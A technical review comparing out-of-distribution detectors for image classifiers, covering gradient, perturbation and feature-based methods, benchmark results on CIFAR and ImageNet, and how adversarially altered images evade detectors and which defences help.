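The sum is closely tied to MSP. When only the predicted class has a probability above $1/C$, it equals $2(p_{\max} - 1/C)$ and ranks images exactly as MSP does. The choice of target also determines which images have larger gradients. If the loss for the predicted class replaces $D$, the norm becomes $2\lVert h\rVert_1(1-p_{\max})$, which shrinks as confidence rises. Huang and colleagues observed smaller gradients for in-distribution images with this loss, the reverse of the pattern with $D$. This helps explain why descriptions of gradient methods conflict. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) cites earlier work that found larger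 and more erratic gradients for OOD images, and *GradPCA* (2025) says such methods assume that OOD inputs trigger distinct or unstable responses. GradNorm, however, treats large gradients as a sign that an image is in-distribution.

*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) argues that GradNorm succeeds because it combines feature size with the output, and that the gradients contribute nothing special. The paper tests gradient scores and gradient-free alternatives on all six pairings of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet with four OOD sets. The table gives average AUROC in percent.

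| Score | Six small pairings | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| GradNorm's output sum alone | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| MSP | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| Energy | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| Feature size × energy | 89.6 | 87.9 |

On the small datasets, removing the feature size improved GradNorm. On ImageNet the feature size mattered, but multiplying it by energy worked better than GradNorm on all four OOD sets. Igoe and colleagues reached 91.7% with another measure of feature size, but they acknowledge choosing it on the test data.

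They also tested the idea that a novel image produces large gradients because the network would have to learn new features to fit it. If so, gradients from the whole network should be more informative than those from the last layer. They designed a score for a task in which the network has to fit the new image while still classifying one training image from each class. The score worked better with the last layer alone (AUROC 92.5%) than with the whole network (78.7%). Huang and colleagues also got better results from the last layer (86.3%) than from all weights (81.1%).

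Later benchmark results fit the critique. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured GradNorm's AUROC at 54.9% for near-OOD images and 57.6% for far-OOD images, against 90.6% and 93.0% for KNN. On ImageNet-1K, GradNorm reached 73.0% and 90.3%, about level with KNN's 71.1% and 90.2%. Feature size is the likely cause of GradNorm's low scores on CIFAR-10, since the output sum behaves much like MSP, which works reasonably well there. In the three-class network, for example, the novel image with features (5, 8) has a feature size of 13 and a GradNorm score of 14.1, well above the familiar image's score of 6.0. fDBD ranks these two images correctly because it divides by the distance from the mean features, while GradNorm multiplies by feature size.

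*GROOD* (2023), a newer gradient-based detector that uses synthetic OOD data, reports a higher AUROC than existing baselines under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. This result does not refute Igoe and colleagues' argument, because testing it requires a comparison with a gradient-free score that has access to the same information.

But their algebra applies only to the last layer's weights. The input gradients in ODIN and PRO pass through every layer, so they can depend on properties of the network that can't be recovered from the features or the logits. Whether those properties help detect novel images is an empirical question.

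### Comparing images with the same clean logits

A matched experiment could answer it. For each novel image, the experimenter would look for a familiar image with the same predicted class and nearly the same value for every logit. Both images would then receive perturbations of the same size: a gradient step that raises the predicted class, a gradient step that lowers it, and random noise. The experimenter would measure the change in log-odds, so that saturation could not distort the comparison. The explanations predict different results:

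| Explanation | Step up | Step down | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatness | Novel images gain more | Novel images lose more | Novel images change more |
| Class features | Familiar images gain more | Familiar images lose more | Little difference |
| Redundancy | No difference | No difference | No difference |

Near-OOD images would be the most useful, because many of them produce logits like those of familiar images, and they are where a detector most needs information beyond the logits. Many far-OOD images might have no close match among familiar images, and with a thousand classes even near-OOD images would rarely match on every logit. Without close matches, the experimenter could train two models to recognise novel images, one from the clean logits and one from the logits plus the responses, and compare them on OOD sets that neither had seen.

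If a difference remained, the next step would be to match the images on their features as well. If the response separated images with equal logits but not images with equal features, it would still be redundant, because an ordinary forward pass already provides the features. The experiment would also need several networks trained on the same data, because AdvProb's results suggest that the direction of the difference can change between networks.

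## Comparison with confidence-based and feature-based detectors

Perturbing an image requires extra passes through the network, so it is worthwhile only if it detects novel images better than a score from one ordinary pass. Chen and colleagues provide the fairest comparison, because they ran PRO, ODIN and the main rivals on the same OpenOOD networks and test sets. They presumably use OpenOOD's reversed definition of FPR95.

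### CIFAR-10

The table gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent. The first three columns are for OpenOOD's default network, and the last is for LRR, the network Chen and colleagues chose for its accuracy on corrupted images. ASH and SCALE adjust the network's activations before computing the energy.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | All six sets | All six sets, LRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2 / 88.0 | 31.7 / 90.7 | 37.2 / 89.8 | 32.9 / 91.6 |
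| ODIN | 76.2 / 82.9 | 57.6 / 88.0 | 63.8 / 86.3 | 68.7 / 78.8 |
| ASH | 86.8 / 75.3 | 79.0 / 78.5 | 81.6 / 77.4 | 40.5 / 92.2 |
| SCALE | 80.5 / 82.6 | 67.5 / 86.4 | 71.8 / 85.1 | 44.4 / 91.8 |
| ViM | 44.8 / 88.7 | 25.1 / 93.5 | 31.7 / 91.9 | 54.9 / 88.1 |
| KNN | 34.0 / 90.6 | 24.3 / 93.0 | 27.5 / 92.2 | 30.0 / 93.3 |
| PRO with GEN | 33.9 / 90.7 | 27.5 / 92.3 | 29.6 / 91.8 | 19.8 / 95.0 |

On the default network, KNN has the best overall averages. PRO matches it on near-OOD images but does worse on far-OOD ones, mainly because of textures, where PRO's FPR95 is 34.9% and KNN's is 24.1%. The overall gap is small for averages over three training runs, and PRO needs no training data, whereas KNN has to store and search the training features.

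Chen and colleagues did not test fDBD, but Stoica and colleagues ran it on the same OpenOOD networks for their counterfactual study. The two papers' baseline figures agree to within a point on the three test sets they share: house numbers, textures and Places365. Averaged over those sets, FPR95 and AUROC were 25.3% and 92.7% for fDBD, 25.7% and 92.5% for KNN, and 28.6% and 92.1% for PRO with GEN. So fDBD, which needs almost no computation, does slightly better than PRO on far-OOD images.

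On LRR, the order reverses and PRO beats KNN. PRO's FPR95 is ten points lower than on the default ResNet-18, while KNN's is higher, and the gap is widest on near-OOD images, at 25.8% for PRO and 40.4% for KNN. But the two networks differ in more than robustness to corruption. LRR is a single network, whereas the ResNet-18 results are averaged over three training runs, and its architecture may also be different. Switching to LRR also raises ViM's FPR95 by 23 points and lowers ASH's by 41, so the features are evidently very different. Chen and colleagues give no KNN or ViM results for their other three robust CIFAR-10 networks, so PRO's clear win over feature-based detectors on this dataset depends on one network.

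### CIFAR-100

Chen and colleagues compared the detectors on the default CIFAR-100 network and on LRR-CARD-Deck, an ensemble of robust networks. RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis score, subtracts an input's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the closest class. Each cell again gives FPR95, then AUROC.

| Detector | Default, near | Default, far | Ensemble, near | Ensemble, far |
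|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.8 / 80.3 | 58.7 / 77.8 | 52.9 / 81.4 | 54.1 / 78.6 |
| GEN | 54.4 / 81.3 | 56.7 / 79.7 | 53.0 / 81.9 | 54.1 / 79.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 / 79.9 | 58.9 / 79.3 | 54.1 / 79.4 | 50.5 / 81.2 |
| SCALE | 55.7 / 81.0 | 54.1 / 81.4 | 77.4 / 67.3 | 58.4 / 78.9 |
| ViM | 62.6 / 75.0 | 50.7 / 81.7 | 85.1 / 58.1 | 73.6 / 65.9 |
| KNN | 61.2 / 80.2 | 53.7 / 82.4 | 69.6 / 72.2 | 37.4 / 87.3 |
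| RMDS | 55.5 / 80.2 | 52.8 / 82.9 | 51.1 / 82.1 | 49.6 / 81.5 |
| PRO with GEN | 54.7 / 81.4 | 56.1 / 79.8 | 52.4 / 82.5 | 55.9 / 78.4 |

For near-OOD images on the default network, every detector except ViM has an AUROC between 79.9% and 81.4%, and PRO's is the highest by a negligible margin. On far-OOD images, RMDS and KNN score about three points higher than PRO. PRO and fDBD perform about equally well on the three far-OOD sets used in both papers, with average AUROCs of 81.1% and 80.6%.

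Chen and colleagues conclude from CIFAR-10 that PRO significantly outperforms feature-based detectors on robust models. Results from the CIFAR-100 ensemble only partly support this. On near-OOD images, PRO beats KNN by ten points of AUROC but is only slightly ahead of RMDS. On far-OOD images, it trails KNN by nine points and RMDS by three.

### ImageNet and activation shaping

On ImageNet, the leading detectors adjust the features of the last hidden layer and then compute the energy. Suppose a familiar image has features of 6, 5, 5 and 4, a novel one has 14, 2, 2 and 2, and the top logit is the sum of the features. Both images then have a top logit of 20.

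- ReAct cuts every feature down to a fixed maximum. With a maximum of 6, the familiar image keeps its logit of 20 and the novel one drops to 12.
- SCALE enlarges the features according to the ratio $r$ that AdaSCALE also uses. If only the strongest feature counts, $r$ is 3.3 for the familiar image and 1.4 for the novel one.
- ASH sets the weaker features to zero and enlarges the rest by a similar factor.

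These methods work if novel images get their confidence from a few unusually strong features and familiar images from many moderate ones.

Chen and colleagues state that activation shaping works best on ImageNet, but their ImageNet results do not include activation-shaping methods. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists OpenOOD results for these methods. The table compares their AUROCs with PRO's, using the best PRO variant for each cell.

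| Detector | Training | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, best variant | Default | 77.7 | 89.6 |
| SCALE | Presumably default | 81.4 | 96.5 |
| PRO, best variant | AugMix | 79.1 | 90.9 |
| ReAct | AugMix | 79.9 | 93.7 |
| ASH | AugMix | 82.2 | 96.1 |

The gaps are approximate because the list seems to mix results from different networks. GEN's near-OOD AUROC, for example, is 79.0% on the list but 76.9% in Chen and colleagues' test of the default network. SCALE and ASH still lead by three to four points on near-OOD images and five to seven on far-OOD images, which is more than the 2.1-point discrepancy in GEN.

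AdaSCALE is the only perturbation-based detector that is competitive at this scale, and it uses its perturbation to tune SCALE. Instability alone is a poor sign of novelty on large datasets. In a later paper, Stoica and colleagues added random noise to each image 25 times and measured how much its GEN score varied. Treating greater variation as a sign of novelty gave an average AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10, 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet. An AUROC below 50% means the scores of familiar images usually varied more than those of novel ones.

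Activation shaping (ASH) is less dependable than its ImageNet results suggest. Its FPR95 was 81.6% on the default CIFAR-10 network but 29.4% on one trained with AugMix, so small images alone don't explain the poor result on the default network.

### The newest common benchmark

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this dependence on training in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The eight OOD test sets included OpenOOD's near and far sets, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

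Krumpl and colleagues tested only one detector from the main perturbation family, ODIN, and did not include PRO, AdaSCALE, adversarial profiles or AdvProb. They tuned ODIN over four temperatures and two step sizes, 0.0014 and 0.0028, so the tuning could not turn the perturbation off, whereas Liang and colleagues' original search could. SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21. GRAM, which compares correlations between activations in many layers with those seen in training, came second with 6.54. Krumpl and colleagues also name NNGuide, ASH and fDBD as leaders, but not ODIN.

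The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, the particular pairing of network and detector explained 21%, and the choice of detector explained only 7%. This comparison on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals shows that training methods that make a classifier more accurate can cause a detector to perform poorly even if it worked well on the ordinary version. MixUp trains on blends of two images, and CutMix trains on images that contain a patch from another image. TorchVision 2 combines both with other techniques.

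| Training | Classification accuracy | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

These training methods compress the features and remove the unusually strong activations that ReAct is designed to cut. GRAM and fDBD depend less on the size of activations, and their AUROCs were on average only about two points lower than with the ordinary network.

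Chen and colleagues advise combining PRO with adversarial training, but the results suggest that strong adversarial training can make detection worse. Averaged over all 21 detectors, AUROC was about 89% for a network trained without adversarial perturbations and 71% for the one trained against the strongest pixel-limited attacks. Classification accuracy also fell, from 76% to 55%, and the detectors most sensitive to this loss were confidence scores such as MSP and GEN, which PRO is built on. Mild adversarial training did little harm. PRO might still improve these scores after strong adversarial training, but on ImageNet they would detect less well to begin with.

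There is less evidence on large pretrained image models. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, RMDS and GRAM, held up fairly well, while activation shaping deteriorated substantially. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, LAPT tunes the text prompts that describe each class. *Respecting Modality Gap* lists LAPT's AUROC as 82.6% on near-OOD images, about level with ASH, and 94.3% on far-OOD images, below ASH. There is no comparable result for PRO, profiles or AdvProb on such models.

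If the best detector depends on the network, a developer would like to choose one by measuring the network itself. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly the features of each class cluster and how well the class averages line up with the last layer's weights. They trained a model on one architecture to use these measurements to shortlist detectors for another, without OOD data for the new network. The best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best available than any single fixed choice did, cutting the average shortfall by 55–80%. That figure overstates the practical benefit, because the developer still has to find the best detector on the shortlist, and a longer list is more likely to contain a good one.

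### What each detector needs

Every detector needs familiar images to set its threshold, so the table lists only the other requirements. F is a forward pass and B is a backward pass. The counts include the original classification.

| Detector | Input gradients | Training data | OOD examples | Second classifier | Passes, 10 classes | Passes, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, energy | No | No | No | No | 1 F | 1 F |
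| ReAct, ASH, SCALE | No | ReAct only, for its maximum | Useful for tuning | No | 1 F | 1 F |
| KNN, ViM | No | Features or their main directions | Useful for tuning KNN | No | 1 F | 1 F |
| fDBD | No | Mean features | No | No | 1 F | 1 F |
| Counterfactual distance | No | Stored features | No | No | 1 F, 9 searches | 1 F, 999 searches |
| ODIN | Yes | No | Useful for tuning | No | 2 F, 1 B | 2 F, 1 B |
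| PRO, five steps | Yes | No | Useful for tuning | No | 6 F, 5 B | 6 F, 5 B |
| Adversarial profiles | Only in advance | Labelled images | No | No | 10 F | 1,000 F |
| AdvProb | Yes | Yes | Yes, for training | Yes | 7 F, 6 B | 7 F, 6 B |

Only profiles and counterfactual distance need more computation as the number of classes grows, because a full profile has one perturbation for every other class. AdvProb could use two fewer backward passes, because four of its probes form two opposite pairs and each pair can share one gradient.

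Besides fDBD and KNN, Liu and Qin timed ViM at 0.70 milliseconds per image, ODIN at 1.34 and the Mahalanobis detector at 2.83. The network alone took 0.53 milliseconds, so ODIN's extra forward and backward pass took about 0.81. At that rate, PRO would take about 4.6 milliseconds with five steps and 6.2 with the maximum of seven.

Counting passes can exaggerate the delay when the copies are independent, because a graphics card can process them together. ROSS, the noise-based detector in Stoica and colleagues' later paper, uses 25 copies but took only 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for MSP. Profiles could benefit in the same way. PRO can't process the steps for one image together, because each step starts from the result of the last. However, MSP's 9.6 milliseconds is slow for a network this small, which suggests that the card had plenty of unused capacity. On a busy server,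 25 copies would take much closer to 25 times as long as one.

### Why some published results cannot share a ranking

AdvProb's average AUROC on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 was 97.0%, and KNN's in Chen and colleagues' tests was 92.2%. This difference does not show that AdvProb is better, because the two averages share only one test set in the same form, the house numbers. AdvProb's other four sets are cropped or resized images, and its second classifier was trained on OOD images from iSUN, which share artefacts with some of those sets. KNN used no OOD images for training, and PRO used OpenOOD's validation images only to choose its settings.

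Adversarial profiles are even harder to compare with other detectors, because Rajabi and Bobba tested them only on handwritten digits and reported neither FPR95 nor AUROC.

Even a well-known detector can move up or down a ranking when the evaluation changes. Three papers give these average FPR95s and AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

| Paper | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 37.2 / 89.8 | 63.8 / 86.3 |
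| Liu and Qin | 60.8 / 90.1 | 42.7 / 91.9 |
| *Dynamic Covariance Calibration* | 50.6 / 91.1 | 33.6 / 91.9 |

ODIN is far worse than MSP in the first paper and clearly better in the other two, partly because the test sets differ. Liu and Qin include iSUN, on which ODIN's FPR95 is 15.1% and MSP's is 54.6%. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* uses iSUN and resized LSUN. In that paper, ODIN's results are also within 0.05 points of the largest logit's on every test set, so ODIN's perturbation was probably tiny or absent.

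The first two papers define FPR95 in opposite ways, which makes their results harder to compare. On house numbers, MSP has almost the same AUROC in both, 91.5% and 91.3%, but its FPR95 is 25.8% in one and 59.5% in the other. The reversed definition probably accounts for much of this difference, although the networks differ too. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes another inflated gain in OOD detection to dataset identity, which is also the concern with AdvProb's results on iSUN.

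A fair test would run profiles and AdvProb on OpenOOD's networks and test sets and give every detector the same OOD validation images. For AdvProb, it would also include a second classifier trained without the probes.

### Choosing a detector

For an ImageNet classifier with ordinary training, SCALE or ASH is the natural first choice. If the network is a transformer or was trained with techniques such as MixUp, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM or RMDS. fDBD suits applications where any delay is unacceptable, and counterfactual distance may be worth the extra computation when someone needs to know why the detector rejected an image.

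A developer who can see only the network's probabilities has to use MSP, GEN or a similar detector. This may be enough if the aim is to catch wrong answers as well as novel images. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images with an AUROC of 84.8%, compared with 63.2% for KNN and 50.0% for GRAM. But MSP is poor at distinguishing difficult familiar images from novel ones. Its AUROC for OOD detection was 90.7% when the network classified the familiar images correctly and 67.7% when it misclassified them. KNN's AUROC fell only from 89.1% to 84.0%.

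PRO makes most sense for a classifier with few classes when the developer has the weights but not the training data, expects near-OOD images and can accept the delay of several passes through the network. The developer should first check that PRO beats plain GEN on that network. ODIN needs the same check against MSP, which it would often fail on the default OpenOOD networks. AdvProb is an option for developers who have OOD examples similar to those expected in use and a separate set for testing. Profiles are still a research method. A traffic-sign classifier would be a reasonable place to try them because it has relatively few classes, and perturbations for pairs of classes have worked best on traffic-sign images.

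## Detection when the input has been adversarially altered

Attacks on images create two separate tasks for a detector. It should flag a familiar image that an attacker has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, and it should reject a novel image that an attacker has altered to look familiar to the detector. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the second task with a mailbox. If a small alteration gets the mailbox past the detector, the classifier may label it a stop sign and trigger the wrong action. The paper also describes the reverse attack, in which an attacker alters a stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the system fails to respond to a real sign.

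Attack sizes below are the maximum change allowed to any pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Many tests use 8/255, or about 0.03.

### Whether an altered familiar image is out-of-distribution

Chen, Li and colleagues argue that a small change to an image doesn't affect whether it is in-distribution, as long as the image still shows the same thing. For example, an altered image of a dog is still in-distribution even if the classifier now labels it a truck. To support this, they attacked the classifier with changes of 1/255 and set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of clean images. The detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the altered CIFAR-10 images and at most 8% of the altered CIFAR-100 images, not far from the 5% they would flag among clean images. This is weak evidence because a low rate could equally mean that the detectors are bad at spotting alterations.

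In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) accept that adversarially altered images keep the same content but want OOD detectors to flag them anyway. They add to the definition a requirement that the alteration change the classifier's attention map, a heatmap of the image regions that most influence its decision. This requirement does not reliably separate attacks from harmless changes. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, changed every label in their tests but often left the heatmap nearly the same. Harmless changes can presumably shift a heatmap too.

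A detector that rejects an altered familiar image is wrong under the first definition and right under the second. A developer would probably find it more useful to ask whether the classifier still labels the image correctly. Rejecting an altered image of a dog prevents a mistake if the classifier has mislabelled it, and is otherwise a false alarm.

### Familiar images altered to fool the classifier

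Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors on images altered by attacks that targeted only the classifier, not the detectors. The PGD changes were at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in percent for separating clean images from altered ones, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
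|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.6 | 86.9 | 4.1 | 60.8 |
| ODIN | 33.3 | 84.0 | 0.9 | 65.5 |
| SCALE | 34.5 | 81.7 | 0.2 | 57.8 |
| KNN | 69.2 | 85.8 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| RMDS | 82.7 | 85.8 | 95.2 | 65.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.5 | 79.6 | 99.95 | 49.2 |

PGD keeps altering an image after the label has changed, so the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class than it usually is in the right one. Reversing MSP's score would detect the altered ImageNet images almost perfectly, but an attacker could avoid detection by stopping earlier, as DeepFool does. The step-counting test of Yu and colleagues also relies on this excess confidence.

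Only the two Mahalanobis-based detectors did well against PGD on ImageNet, and neither did well against DeepFool. PGD probably moves the features outside the region that training images occupy, whereas DeepFool's minimal change leaves them between two known classes.

*TriScore* proposes a detector that combines an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary in feature space, the stability of the prediction when the image is flipped or cropped, and an energy score. Averaged over ten attacks on four ImageNet networks, its AUROC was between 62% and 72%, compared with 59% to 71% for PRO and 48% to 64% for ODIN. These attacks also did not target the detectors, and *TriScore* acknowledges that its method does not withstand an attacker who does.

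Adversarial profiles, as mentioned earlier, caught 59% to 65% of altered digits.

### When stability helps, and how an attacker removes it

Kalita and Singh's consistency score, measured under six mild image changes, added almost nothing to the clean output on ordinary images, but they predicted that adversarially altered images would be an exception. They tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks with PGD attacks of three sizes. The figures are again AUROCs in percent for separating clean images from altered ones.

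| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 82.9 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| Consistency, noise only | 58.3 | 22.4 | 6.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 72.3 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| Feature shift, all six changes | 91.4 | 93.6 | 88.8 |

The prediction held in all 42 runs at every attack size. The feature shift detected attacks best at each size, although it had been worse than MSP at detecting novel images. Noise alone, which had beaten MSP on house numbers, failed badly against the larger attacks. Its standard deviation was only 0.01, so it may have been too weak to move an image out of the wrong class.

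Kalita and Singh then gave the attacker the second aim of keeping the new prediction stable under the same six changes. They tried three weightings of this aim on four of the networks.

| Weight on stability | Labels changed, 4/255 | AUROC, 4/255 | Labels changed, 8/255 | AUROC, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 81% | 100% | 76% |
| 1 | 70% | 67% | 86% | 67% |
| 5 | 6% | 9% | 9% | 5% |

At the highest weight, detection fails because the altered images become more stable than clean ones. But the attack at that weight also rarely changes the label, so the classifier still gets most of the missed images right. Among the altered images, the consistency score still separates correct predictions from wrong ones at every weight, with an AUROC of 79% to 87%.

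The middle weight is more worrying because most attacks still succeed, and a detector with an AUROC of 67% would probably miss the majority at any tolerable false-alarm rate. A weight between 1 and 5, or a better attack, might do more damage. Kalita and Singh tested only one form of the adaptive attack and do not claim adversarial robustness.

Another way to check a frozen classifier is to train a second network. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) start with a copy of the classifier and train it to recover the correct label from images altered to mislead both networks. At test time, the detector rejects an image if the copy assigns low probability to the class the original chose. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 5.6% of clean images. Against attackers who targeted both networks with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, its AUROC was 79%, and 57% of the successful attacks on the classifier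 also passed the detector.

The copy had trained only on attacks that limited the change to each pixel value. When the attack instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to 3.0, about 96% passed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found a similar weakness on house numbers but not on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, where 38% passed.

### Novel images altered to look familiar

*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) showed that adversarially altered novel images can get past ODIN and classifiers trained to have low confidence on novel inputs. Up to 47.5% got past the trained classifiers. Both methods rely on confidence being low for novel images, and adversarial attacks are good at raising it.

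Chen, Li and colleagues lowered the scores of familiar images and raised those of novel ones. Changes of 1/255 were enough to reverse the ranking on CIFAR-10. AUROC fell from 91.6% to 10.3% for MSP, from 93.9% to 28.5% for ODIN and from 88.5% to 32.5% for a Mahalanobis detector. So although the Mahalanobis score appeared strong against PGD in Lorenz and colleagues' tests, it offers little protection once the attacker targets the detector. AUROC fell less on traffic signs, from 98.5% to 73.3% for MSP.

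Detectors built on larger pretrained models are still vulnerable to adversarial changes. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) shows that small targeted changes easily move images across the detector's threshold in either direction, even with CLIP and the strongest detectors of the time. The attacks reduced the performance of ensembles and the relative Mahalanobis score (RMDS) less than that of other methods.

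The usual remedy is to retrain the network. ALOE, the defence that Chen, Li and colleagues propose, trains the classifier on altered familiar images and altered outliers, with a uniform prediction as the target for the outliers. Its AUROC was still 91.3% under their attack of size 1/255.

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) trained ALOE and other defences for attacks of size 8/255, then retested them at that size. On CIFAR-10, ALOE with MSP had an AUROC of 84.3% without an attack, 66.4% when the attacker altered only familiar images, 53.8% when only novel images were altered, and 28.7% when both were. Altering both in effect doubles the permitted change, because the two sets of scores move towards each other. Under this attack, every earlier defence in their comparison did worse than guessing, and the best had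 an AUROC of 41.5%.

Some of these failures had gone unnoticed because the tests were weak. The original tests of one defence, OSAD, attacked the classifier instead of the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured its AUROC at 81.3% under that kind of attack and 54.4% when the attack targeted the detector.

The ATD defence trains a separate network to distinguish familiar features from real and generated outliers, using features from an adversarially trained classifier. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 94.3% without an attack and 69.3% when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC under the same attack was 55.3%.

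Later work has continued to rely on training. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) uses a loss that draws in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs towards separate stable points, so that the effects of small perturbations fade. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines adversarial training with a smoother loss surface. Its reported results are averages over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks. Neither method can be used when the classifier must stay frozen.

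### Why a probe in one direction protects unevenly

ODIN and PRO leave the classifier unchanged, and each partly counteracts one kind of attack. In their paper on smoothing, Stoica and colleagues report that PRO protects better against attacks that lower the scores of familiar images, and argue that ODIN should protect better against attacks that raise the scores of novel ones.

This is surprising because PRO lowers scores, which should undo an attack that raised them. A likely explanation is that a strong attack leaves an image at a local peak or trough, where its score is nearly flat. In the earlier two-image example, a PRO step lowers the familiar image's margin by 0.2 and the novel image's by 0.9.

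- If an attacker has pushed the familiar image into a trough, it has little further to fall, while the untouched novel image still loses 0.9. PRO helps.
- If an attacker has pushed the novel image onto a peak, a small step barely lowers it, while the untouched familiar image still loses 0.2. PRO makes the ranking worse.

ODIN's upward step helps separate unaltered familiar images from attacked novel ones, because it raises the familiar images' scores while the attacked images' scores stay at a local maximum. But it makes unaltered novel images harder to separate from attacked familiar ones, because it raises the novel images' scores while the attacked images' scores stay at a local minimum.

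The CIFAR-100 results at 4/255 fit this account. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the OOD sets.

| Detector | Attack lowers familiar images | Attack raises novel images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.40 | 21.83 |
| ODIN | 27.76 | 31.36 |
| fDBD | 32.94 | 30.40 |
| PRO with fDBD | 38.82 | 28.38 |

ODIN does worse than MSP in the first column and better in the second, although its temperature may explain part of that difference. PRO improves fDBD in the first column and worsens it in the second. The paper's text swaps ODIN's two values and concludes that ODIN does worse against the raising attack, but the paper's own argument fits the order in the table instead.

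The pattern is weaker for small attacks. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, PRO improved GEN's AUROC by 16 points against the raising attack and by 10 points against the lowering one. A small attack may leave novel images short of the peak score, so PRO can still lower their scores. The size of the attack relative to PRO's own perturbation also matters, since PRO's sample settings change a pixel value by at most 0.005 in total, about a sixth of the change an 8/255 attack can make.

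### ROSS: measuring stability without a direction

ROSS, the noise-based detector of Stoica and colleagues, computes an existing score, such as GEN, for each of 25 noisy copies of the image. The median of the 25 scores, $S_{\mathrm{med}}$, replaces the original score. The median absolute deviation, $\sigma_{\mathrm{med}}$, measures instability: it is the median distance between the 25 scores and their own median. The final score is

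$$S_{\mathrm{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\mathrm{med}}) + \max(0,\,S_{\mathrm{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\mathrm{med}}}\right)$$

The threshold $S_{95}$ is the median score that 95% of familiar validation images exceed, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.05. Only images that score above the threshold get a bonus for stability.

This example uses MSP as the base score, a threshold of 0.60 and only five copies, to keep the arithmetic short. The copies of a familiar image score 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. The median is 0.90 and the deviations from it are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, so $\sigma_{\mathrm{med}}$ is 0.01. The final score is 0.60 + 0.30 × (1 + 0.05/0.01) = 2.40. The copies of a novel image score 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.98 and 1.00. The median is also 0.90, but $\sigma_{\mathrm{med}}$ is 0.10, so the final score is 0.60 + 0.30 × 1.5 = 1.05.

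Without the threshold, a far-OOD image with a steady score of 0.40 would also receive a large bonus, but ROSS leaves its score at 0.40. The threshold is essential, because dividing the median by the instability without a threshold gave an AUROC of only 39.0% on CIFAR-10.

These are the CIFAR-10 results for attacks of size 8/255, again as AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Attack lowers familiar images | Attack raises novel images |
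|---|---|---|
| GEN | 26.04 | 3.51 |
| ODIN | 24.81 | 5.62 |
| fDBD | 35.54 | 17.86 |
| PRO with GEN | 55.99 | 10.54 |
| PRO with fDBD | 54.11 | 19.62 |
| ROSS with GEN | 56.85 | 54.32 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 59.10 | 58.81 |

ROSS does about equally well against attacks in both directions, and its advantage over PRO against the raising attack is large. The protection is still slight, since 58.81% is not far above guessing. On CIFAR-100, ROSS with fDBD scored 42.59% and 44.72%, both worse than guessing. ATD, which needs training, scored 83.7% and 86.2% under one-sided attacks of the same size on CIFAR-10, though on a different mix of OOD sets.

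The smoothing may explain most of ROSS's robustness. On unaltered images, the stability bonus raised AUROC from 83.73% to 84.72% on CIFAR-10 and made practically no difference on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Stoica and colleagues do not report results under attack for the median without the bonus, so the bonus's contribution to robustness is unknown.

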